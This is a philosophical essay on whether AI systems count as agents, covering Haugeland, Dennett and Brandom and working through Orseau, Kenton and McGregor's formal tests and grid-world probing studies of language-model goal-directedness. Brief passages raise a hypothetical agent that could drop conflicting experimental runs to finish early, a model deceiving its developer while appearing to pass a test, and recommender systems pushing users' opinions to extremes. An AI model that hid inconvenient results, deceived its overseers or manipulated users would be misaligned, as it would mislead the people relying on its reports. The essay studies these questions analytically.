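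Language models now usually handle sentences like this without a list of facts about pens. That doesn't refute Haugeland, who said he knew of no proof that the problem was unsolvable. He thought the neglect of perception and skilled action was the deeper fault. In his posthumous essay *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, he also rejects the assumption that the rational intellect is all there is to the mind, and stresses love, integrity and commitment. On this view, a machine could reason very well and still lack important parts of a mind.

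Haugeland's one specific reason for denying responsibility to computers is that, unlike people, they can't choose whether to follow the rules they receive. A computer's operating system can stop a less important program from running, but the machine can't refuse to run its highest-priority program if the code is well formed. Haugeland rejects as "absurd, and even vile" the suggestion that a person who refuses an order out of love or conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule. He thinks a responsible person can tell what she ought to do from what others tell her to do, and decides who she is by acting on the difference.

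Haugeland's one argument for this conviction is weak. In the same interview he rejects Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules. Haugeland says the man's lack of understanding is beside the point because he is only one part of the system. The same reply works against Haugeland's own argument. A processor can't depart from its program, but a nerve cell can't depart from the laws of chemistry either, and it doesn't follow that a person can't refuse an order. A language model can decline a user's request while the processor carries out every instruction in its program. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so such a refusal isn't evidence of conscience, but it does show that being unable to disobey one's program is different from being unable to disobey people.

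In their 1987 encyclopedia entry, Dennett and Haugeland discuss the idea that no artefact could have the kind of intentionality people have, and call it a persuasive theme that "is not really an argument". Haugeland later made a narrower claim, limited to computational machines, and named the ability he said they lack. The claim still needs a reason why no computation could produce that ability.

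### Applying the standard to language models

Jacob Browning argues similarly in *Personhood and AI* (2023). He distinguishes being a person from being clever, and says that persons are autonomous, respond to norms and are culpable for their actions. He takes the inconsistency and dishonesty of language models as evidence that they aren't persons. This evidence is suggestive, but people are inconsistent and dishonest too. Haugeland's criterion is how a speaker responds to a contradiction once it has been discovered.

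The philosopher Josefa Toribio, who revises Haugeland's criticisms of other theories, distinguishes three ways a system can go wrong, and her distinctions apply well to language models. A model malfunctions if a faulty chip makes it print gibberish. If the model is working normally and gives the wrong date for a battle, but can't be held responsible for the mistake, that is what she calls "mindless misrepresentation". She reserves "cognitive error" for mistakes the system is responsible for. A Haugelandian sceptic would say that language models make only the first two kinds of error.

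A model falls short of Haugeland's standard if it withdraws a correct answer as soon as a user objects, because none of its claims can then hold against a conflicting one. It also falls short if it defends every answer regardless of the evidence. But these are failings of particular models, and developers can try to correct them.

Better evidence would come from a case in which a system had something to lose by taking responsibility. Suppose a company tells a language-model agent to run experiments confirming its theory of how a catalyst works, and scores the agent on how quickly it finishes. When the results don't fit the theory, the agent could leave out the conflicting runs and finish early. Instead it recalibrates the instruments and repeats the experiment without being told to. That would look like the first kind of responsibility. If the conflict persisted, and the agent concluded that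 the theory was wrong, told the company so against its instructions and rebuilt its work around another theory, that would look like the second kind. The agent would also have to stand by the new theory when its operators complained, and give up that theory too if the results went against it.

Even this conduct might be imitation. Language models are trained on many stories about scientists who defy their employers for the sake of the truth, and later training may reward similar behaviour. Investigators would therefore want to see the agent act the same way in unfamiliar subjects, and in cases where training had rewarded the opposite. They would also want to know whether the conflict in the results caused the agent to change course, or whether the agent only wrote that it had.

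Haugeland could still insist that the agent was only running its highest-priority program, but he could say that whatever the agent did. No observation could then contradict his claim about machines, which is the same complaint he makes about astrology.

The limit Haugeland placed on the second kind of responsibility suggests another way machines might have original intentionality. If a chemist can think about acids because some of her colleagues would be ready to abandon the theory, perhaps a machine in the same laboratory could rely on those colleagues too. To exclude the machine, Haugeland would have to say that the chemist could take that responsibility herself if she had to, and that the machine never could.

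## A moving shape in a grid world: calculating whether a system is an agent

Haugeland gave no procedure for testing whether a machine takes responsibility. Dennett's criterion is easier to turn into a procedure, because it concerns how well a description predicts behaviour, and statisticians already know how to score predictions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give formulas for calculating the probability that a system is an agent from a record of its behaviour.

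Orseau and colleagues start from two ways of describing a system. Describing it as a device means stating directly which output follows each input. Describing it as an agent means specifying a utility function, which scores every outcome, and assuming that the system usually does whatever will score best. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which describing the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground does not. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device means listing many apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves fairly well. On this account, a system can be an agent even if, like this network, it only reacts to the current board. Orseau and colleagues leave out Dennett's design stance and compare only the physical and intentional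 stances.

### Balloons, walls and 24 situations

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The experimenter chooses its path, so the triangle has no internal mechanism to discover, and the calculation uses only the path.

A device in this world responds to what is in the square in front of it (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and to which way it last moved. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations, which Orseau and colleagues call contexts. A deterministic device rule specifies one of four moves for each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or more than 10¹⁴. One of them is to go straight until there is a wall ahead and then turn.

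An agent in this world has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. For every square and every goal, the observer works out which moves lie on a quickest route. She allows for exceptions by both devices and agents, at a rate she doesn't know in advance. Before she sees the path, she assumes that either the device description or the agent description is right, and gives each a probability of one half.

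### Ten moves up a corridor

A small example shows how Orseau and colleagues' formulas work. The example and its arithmetic are my own.

Suppose the triangle has just moved up, and then makes ten more moves up a long corridor toward the magenta balloon, stopping short of it. Each move is the single best one for reaching that balloon, and the other three balloons are behind the triangle. Before each of the ten moves, the square ahead is empty and the previous move was up, so all ten happen in the same context.

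The observer first works out how probable these moves are if the triangle wants the magenta balloon. Let ε be the chance that an agent makes a move that isn't among the best. She averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely. If k of the T moves were among the best, the average of (1 − ε)ᵏ × εᵀ⁻ᵏ is

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from T. If several moves are equally good at some step, she divides the probability of a good move evenly among them, and she does the same with the bad ones. Here T and k are both 10 and there is only one best move each time, so the answer is 1/11, or about 0.09.

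She then does the same for the other goals. For an agent that wanted the red balloon, all ten moves would be mistakes, each of them one of three possible mistakes. The probability is (1/3)¹⁰ × 1/11, which is about 0.0000015. The agent mixture, G, is the average over all N goals:

G = (sum of the probabilities for each goal) / N = (1/11 + 3 × 0.0000015) / 4 ≈ 0.0227.

For devices, she doesn't need to go through 10¹⁴ rules one at a time. In each context she counts how often the triangle moved up, down, left and right. If these counts are a, b, c and d, the context contributes

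3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (a + b + c + d + 3)!,

and the device mixture, D, is the product over all the contexts. Here there is one context with ten moves up, so D = 3! × 10!/13!, or about 0.0035.

Because the two descriptions started with equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = G / (G + D) = 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.87.

The agent description scores higher because it makes more specific predictions. An observer who assumes that the triangle wants the magenta balloon gives the first move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11, as she learns that it rarely makes mistakes. If she assumes that it is a device, she starts with no idea which of four moves it prefers in this context, so her probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and eventually 10/13. The agent description's total probability must also be multiplied by 1/4, because she didn't know at the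 start which balloon the triangle wanted, but after ten moves it is still higher than the device description's.

### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues ran the calculation on six paths. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so a lower score is better. Each one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | More probable description |
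|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning on meeting a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then toward another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

On the roundabout route the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent, because reaching that balloon at all is difficult, and a rule based only on the next square does not easily explain how it got there. The wall-follower does not count as an agent, because a rule about turning predicts its path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

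The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues changed the agent formula. Under the original formula, which gives an agent a single goal for the whole path, the triangle's agent score is 92.14, and the device description fits much better. They therefore let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, which lowered the score to 30.30. This assumption is reasonable, since people do change their minds halfway, but the result depends on it, and the path itself doesn't show that it is right.

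When the triangle moves at random, the calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that it is a device. This probability is high only because the calculation includes no third option. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 every time would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than the score of either description, so neither description has found a pattern.

### Four goals or four hundred

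Now suppose a second observer watches the same ten moves up the corridor. She thinks the triangle might be heading for any of 400 places, all equally likely, and all of them except the magenta balloon are behind the triangle. She divides by 400 where the first observer divided by 4, so her G is about 0.00023. Her D is still 0.0035, so her probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.06.

The two observers agree about the path, the device rules and the starting odds. They disagree about whether the triangle is an agent only because one of them considered more goals. With 26 goals, the probability that it is an agent would have been one half. More evidence would raise the second observer's probability, since the agent description keeps making the bolder predictions, but the triangle would have to walk straight up the corridor for 47 moves before she thought it more likely than not to be an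 agent.

On Dennett's test, a path contains a real pattern if it can be described in fewer bits than a bare list of its moves. A bare list of these ten moves, each chosen from four, takes 20 bits. The device description takes about 8.2 bits, and the agent description takes about 5.5 bits with four goals or 12.1 with four hundred. All of these are under 20 bits, so the path contains a real pattern whichever way the observer describes it. The list of goals affects only which description is shorter.

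Orseau and colleagues accept this. They call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. But it is subjective only in a limited sense, because anyone who starts with the same four goals and device rules must get 0.87, as must a computer with no beliefs or desires about the triangle. The calculation therefore doesn't start Brandom's regress of interpreters. Somebody still has to choose the list of goals, though, because the triangle's path doesn't determine it.

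Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program could simulate, and giving each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so that simpler devices count for more. The problem is that one of these programs can contain a general planner, and adding a goal to it produces a "device" that does whatever an agent with that goal would do. The agent description can then never be much shorter than the device description. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would lower the weight of devices that contain a planner. But if planning time is penalised for devices and not for agents, everything may start to look like an agent, so they propose lowering the weight of agents to compensate. These repairs are sensible, but each one is another decision by the person doing the calculation, so the result still depends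 on the observer.

### Moving the balloon

A clockwork toy that marches straight ahead would make the same ten moves up the corridor as an animal that wanted the balloon. We can tell them apart by moving the balloon and seeing what happens. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition on this idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently and it could find out about the change.

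Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A method that looks only at results may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already too short to compress. This second objection is hard to answer. The first is less damaging, because an observer could include trials with the balloon in different places in the data she gives Orseau's formulas, and the clockwork toy would then score badly as an agent. The important difference is that Kenton and colleagues require those trials, while Orseau and colleagues' method returns a probability without them.

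Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

The experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and run enough trials for the mouse to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted to the change. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times out of four.

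A mouse that adapts to changes in the ice might want to be on the right-hand square for its own sake, or only because the cheese is there. A further experiment can distinguish the two by making the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it wanted to be on that square only to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system. One assumption is that agents always respond in the best possible way to a change, which few real agents do.

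The method can affect judgements about safety. A system that recommends articles may learn to make people's opinions more extreme, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. Some researchers have proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of people's past reactions. If those reactions had been different, the model and the recommendations would have been different too. By their test, the system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

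Whether a simple machine passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the thermostat attached to it keeps making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, because after training the system no longer changes when its actions have new effects. This fits Dennett's view that a young cuckoo's reasons belong to natural selection, since the chick can't revise them.

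Language models are a less clear case. Their weights usually stay fixed after training too, but people can tell a language model in ordinary words that a command that used to copy files now deletes them. Kenton and colleagues mention such messages as an easy way to tell humans about a change. If a language-model agent reads the message and stops using the command, it seems to have adapted without retraining.

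The observer's assumptions matter here too, because the observer chooses which variables to model. If the experimenters leave out the cheese but include the mouse's position, the algorithm will label the position as the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse, which may want cheese only if it comes with olives, would count as wanting cheese unless the experimenters also tested olives. Commenting on zac_kenton's post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that he saw the paper's primary value as clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

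### A machine that might be reasoning

One can check whether a system's internal states could be the beliefs of a rational agent, rather than comparing predictions or changing the system's surroundings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for machines whose workings are completely known. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker gets clues about the state of the world but can't see it directly, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

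Their interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. It must meet two conditions. When the machine receives an input, the belief assigned to its next state must be the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the previous belief and that input. And in every state, the machine's output must be the best action given that state's belief and the goal.

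Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which it updates by a fixed formula. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, the formula changes it to 0.648. The number can be interpreted as the machine's confidence that a hidden switch is in position 1. In the decision problem they use, the machine's action at 0.5 gives the switch a 0.45 chance of being in position 1 at the next step. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.9 if the switch is in position 1 and 0.4 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, the same number as the formula. The two also match at every other step, and the machine's outputs are optimal for the rewards in the problem.

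There doesn't have to be a switch. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation, so the machine could be connected to something completely different, or to nothing. Biehl and Virgo regard this as an advantage, because an agent can reason consistently from a mistaken picture of the world. The 1987 encyclopedia entry similarly said that someone can want a diamond that has never existed. But this freedom of interpretation also makes consistency a weak test. It excludes interpretations that conflict with how the machine works, without showing that the machine has any connection to the things it supposedly has beliefs about.

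### Why so many goals fit

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how weak such a test can be when it uses only behaviour. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs. She attributes to the system a supposed environment and a success signal that the system never sees. Her attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

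By this standard, every system has beliefs and goals. If success in the supposed environment doesn't depend on what the system does, any behaviour is optimal. That case is trivial, but McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic system, there is an environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. The theorist can suppose that if the system ever does anything else, it can no longer succeed. In this sense, the triangle moves up because it believes that any other move would make its goal impossible to achieve. Dennett's lectern can likewise be said to stay where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world.

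There are also many less contrived interpretations, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. The triangle may want the magenta balloon and know where it is, or want the red one and be wrong about where it is. Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem in their grid world by assuming that an agent knows the map.

McGregor and colleagues give a subtler example. A system acts once and then finds itself in one of two environments, X or Y, which it can't tell apart. With probability 0.9 it has already succeeded and is in X. Otherwise it has not succeeded and is in Y. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The system needs only one success, so it should choose B, because its choice doesn't matter if it is in X. Someone who sees it choose B could say that it is sure it is in Y. She could equally say that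 it thinks X is much more likely but has worked out that its choice matters only in Y. The two attributions involve very different beliefs but predict the same action.

In the technical companion paper, McGregor and colleagues (*Formalising the intentional stance 2*, 2025) say that their results call into question whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues propose. This is too strong if it means that the earlier calculation fails. Orseau's observer asks whether the goals she considered likely beforehand predict the triangle's path better than device rules do, not whether some goal or other fits it. A goal such as "make exactly these ten moves" would fit perfectly, but it would have a very small weight on any reasonable list. The theorem does show that the observer's conclusion depends almost entirely on the weights. Without them, she couldn't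 distinguish an agent from a clockwork toy by the triangle's path, or even by knowing completely how it would behave in every situation.

McGregor and colleagues concede that they can't yet use their framework to tell which permissible attributions are better, which they describe as a crucial missing part of Dennett's idea. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can compute or remember. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but can never remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one in four chance of getting it right, which is the best he can do. Random behaviour would look pointless in a driver with a perfect memory, but it makes sense for this one. An observer who knows a system's limits may therefore be able to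 attribute simpler and more plausible goals to it.

Their framework also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that squaring the number of biscuits in it gives 49. If passing a test and deceiving the developer always happened together, no calculation of this kind could determine which one an agent was trying to do.

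### The triangle turns back

These definitions are about what a system would do if it had a certain goal, whereas Brandom's account of goals is about what a person has committed herself to. A calculation can be correct about what a system would do without addressing commitments.

Suppose that after its ten moves toward the magenta balloon, the triangle turns round and makes ten moves back down the corridor. With Orseau and colleagues' basic formulas, the probability that it is an agent falls from 0.87 to about four in a million, and the observer decides that it never had a goal. If she allows agents to change their goals, the probability instead rises to more than 0.98, and she decides that the triangle has a new goal, because it now seems to be heading for one of the balloons that were behind it. (Both new probabilities are again the present author's calculations.)

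Now suppose that Ana promised Ben the magenta balloon, walked toward it, and turned back just before reaching it. Ben may also conclude that she has changed her mind, but her turning back isn't evidence that she never promised, so she still owes him the balloon or an explanation.

The formulas allow for mistakes. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, the observer could still attribute that goal to it and call some of the steps bad. Brandom would recognise this as the separation he insists on between attributing a goal and assuming that the system will act rationally. But the steps are bad only by the standard of a goal the observer chose from her list. The triangle need not be able to treat them as mistakes, and nobody is entitled to an explanation of them.

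The experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe come closer, since they could show whether a system responds to being held to its word. A trader might declare all his goods at the border while customs officers are working and stop when they go home. The experiment would correctly show that he cares about avoiding fines, but not that he still has to pay duty at night, because that doesn't depend on how he adapts. An honest trader who declares everything whether or not anyone is watching wouldn't respond to the officers leaving, but he is bound by the same rules.

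One could try to add the missing people to the model. McGregor and colleagues list several interacting systems as a subject for future work, and such a model might include agents that keep track of what the others have said they will do and penalise them for not doing it. This would be a useful model of Ana and Ben. But Brandom's objection to Haugeland's early account of norms would apply to it. A good enough model would predict that the villagers in Brandom's example beat the man whose leaf they failed to see. To say that they were wrong to beat him, someone has to apply the rule about leaves as well as predict who will enforce it.

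## A language-model agent examined from outside and inside

An observer who decides that the triangle wants the magenta balloon has watched it only in certain corridors. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this limits the intentional stance as a definition of agency. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually argue that a system with the wrong goal will do something nobody has seen it do before. But if "it has this goal" only means that treating the system as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour, it is unclear why the predictions should stay reliable in that new situation. None of the situations in which people have checked them involved human extinction. Shah accepts the stance as an account of what people ordinarily mean by an agent, but he thinks a forecast of new behaviour needs other support, such as facts about the system's mechanism or the kinds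 of behaviour its training tends to produce.

Someone replied in the same discussion that observers can require an interpretation both to fit past behaviour and to predict well in unfamiliar situations. To find such an interpretation, they would have to match the processes that cause the behaviour, and so make assumptions about how the system works inside. The intentional stance would still define what having a goal means, and the assumptions would explain why a particular attribution should remain accurate in new situations.

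This saves the definition but concedes Shah's practical point. Another participant mentioned a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet is moving it. An observer may predict the ball's movements very well by assuming it has a destination, but those predictions will fail once someone removes the magnet.

### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a score of how much a supposed goal improves predictions of what a system does. Orseau and colleagues had earlier calculated the probability that a system is an agent instead.

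In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The observer predicts each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β represents how consistently the mouse pursues the cheese. She then chooses the β that predicts best. If n actions are available, the score for one decision is

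the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)].

The best β here is ln 2, which gives the mouse a 0.8 chance of going toward the cheese. The first term then averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing by coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse goes toward or away from the cheese as often as it does by accident.

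The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues saw little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Shah's problem also remains, because two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one different first move takes them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that understanding a network's mechanism might separate its real goals from ones that merely fit the situations observed so far, but thought the methods for doing this were still at an early stage.

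### Failing and not trying

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a paper that Shah co-wrote, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

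One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of about 10 per cent. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by its possible gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less well, and could average at best 16.2 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

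To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They recorded its errors and simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building without taking more.

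Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Two OpenAI models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

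The method assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one, so a model equally careless at both would seem to be doing its best. A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing another goal, since developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

### Crossing the grid

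*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February 2026, adds evidence from inside the network. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internals outsiders can inspect. The model had to take the shortest route through a grid with walls to a square marked G. It received the whole grid as rows of letters and symbols and reasoned in writing before each move.

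The researchers let the agent see the whole grid because hiding parts of it made failures hard to interpret. An agent that wandered might no longer have G as its goal, or it might just be bad at exploring. When parts of the grid were hidden, the model walked back over its own path, entered known dead ends, and rarely wrote anything about its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly.

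The main tests used grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, ranging from open floors to mazes. For each of the thirty combinations of size and wall density, the agent attempted ten grids ten times each. All its moves were on a shortest route on open floors, compared with about two-thirds in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. This counts against the idea that the agent simply tends to move right or down. But the changed grids were still of the same kind and came with the same instructions, so the result is only a small step toward answering Shah.

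### A key with no door

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the agent had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. Fetching the key is an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts. Three-quarters of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In a third set of grids, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of attempts and reached G slightly less often than on identical grids without a key (71 against 76 per cent).

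The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route doesn't always override this association. A simpler possibility is that the instructions made a key seem important even when there was no door, because they explained at some length that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

The moves alone don't determine which goal to attribute. The agent might want the key as well as G, or it might want only G and wrongly expect to need the key. McGregor and colleagues' proofs show that such alternatives always exist. Evidence about what the agent believes could rule some of them out.

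### A map inside the network

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which later steps use to produce the next token. To find out what information these contain, the researchers trained probes, small separate programs that take activations as input and predict some fact about the situation. One probe took the activations from just before the model began reasoning, together with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map, which the researchers treat as the agent's beliefs about the grid.

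The best probe classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. Even so, its best estimate of the location of the agent or G was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, classified 39 per cent of squares correctly on the 11 × 11 grids, compared with 76 per cent for the best probe. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the grid, but not in a simple form.

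The researchers could now judge each move against both the map and the grid. If the agent turned left when G was on the right, but the map showed G on the left, the agent may have been pursuing G with a false belief about where G was.

| Grid size | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were correct on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
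| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58 per cent of the agent's mistakes were correct moves according to the map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue G. Everitt and colleagues wanted to draw this distinction, and here it rests on the map rather than on behaviour.

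But the 58 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent uses the map. If G is up and to the right on an open floor, two of the four possible moves are correct, so many of the agent's mistakes would be correct moves on a slightly inaccurate map even if the agent never used it. It would help to know how many would be correct on an equally inaccurate map drawn at random.

The two kinds of evidence in the table also disagree. At every grid size, the real grid accounts for more of the agent's moves than the map does, but the map should account for more if the agent were steering by it. The researchers think this happened because they reduced a blurred map to a single most likely position for the agent and for G. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid. That fits their explanation, but some improvement was bound to happen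 because allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

### Reading and steering

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from those after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From the activations before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because an agent moving down a corridor usually keeps going the same way.

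The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent once the model had finished reasoning, even though the agent was about to move. The researchers suggest that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the grid with information about the next step. The written reasoning may also partly replace the map, since the model can read its own text as it continues.

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To check this, the researchers made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or G, so that each grid had a different correct move. They copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on the other, a technique called activation patching. Copying them at a single layer (one of the successive stages of the network's calculation) never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers together did change the move, but only at some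 positions in the text, including those of the grid itself. Replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result doesn't show which part of the calculation directs the agent toward G.

The agent's behaviour is therefore fairly good evidence that, on these grids, it acts as if it wanted to reach G, though it also tends to be drawn to keys. The probes show that the network contains rough information about where G is and what the agent will do next, but nobody has yet shown that the decoded map guides the agent.

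### Successful interpretation or a state inside

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish two traditions that would treat this evidence differently. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and that its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske require an internal state that represents the goal and helps cause behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) take the interpretationist side in *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide*.

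For an interpretationist, the agent's moves across the grids could be enough to show that it wants to reach G, regardless of the probe results. The map would only help an observer choose between rival attributions, such as whether the agent wants the key or wrongly expects to need it.

A representationalist would need more evidence than this study provides to say that the agent represents G *as a goal*. The map shows where G is, which corresponds to a belief, and an agent told to avoid G would need the same information. The patching experiment changed where things were on the grid, but not whether the agent was supposed to reach G. To find a representation of the goal, researchers could give the model the same grid with instructions to reach G in one case and avoid it in the other, look for a state that differs between the two, and check whether changing only that state makes the agent switch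 from approaching G to avoiding it.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, combines the two approaches. He treats meeting Dennett's criterion as enough for minimal goal-directedness. More demanding goal-directed control requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose actions using both representations. A system that has only learned which action usually leads to a good outcome in each situation doesn't meet this standard, even if it behaves the same way in familiar situations. If an outcome lost its value, such a system would keep pursuing it for a while, whereas an agent that represented the outcome's value would stop.

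Representationalism could help with Shah's problem here, since knowing the mechanism gives some reason to expect certain behaviour in a new situation. But the probes' success needs explaining as much as the interpreter's does, because the researchers also trained and tested the probes on grids of the same kind. A probe that finds the goal on a 15 × 15 grid may find nothing useful when the agent is booking flights.

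Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and much less behavioural evidence than they have about people. The grid experiments suggest that this advantage is smaller than it looks. Even when the agent was about to move and its written reasoning had nearly settled the choice, a probe could identify the move only two times out of three.

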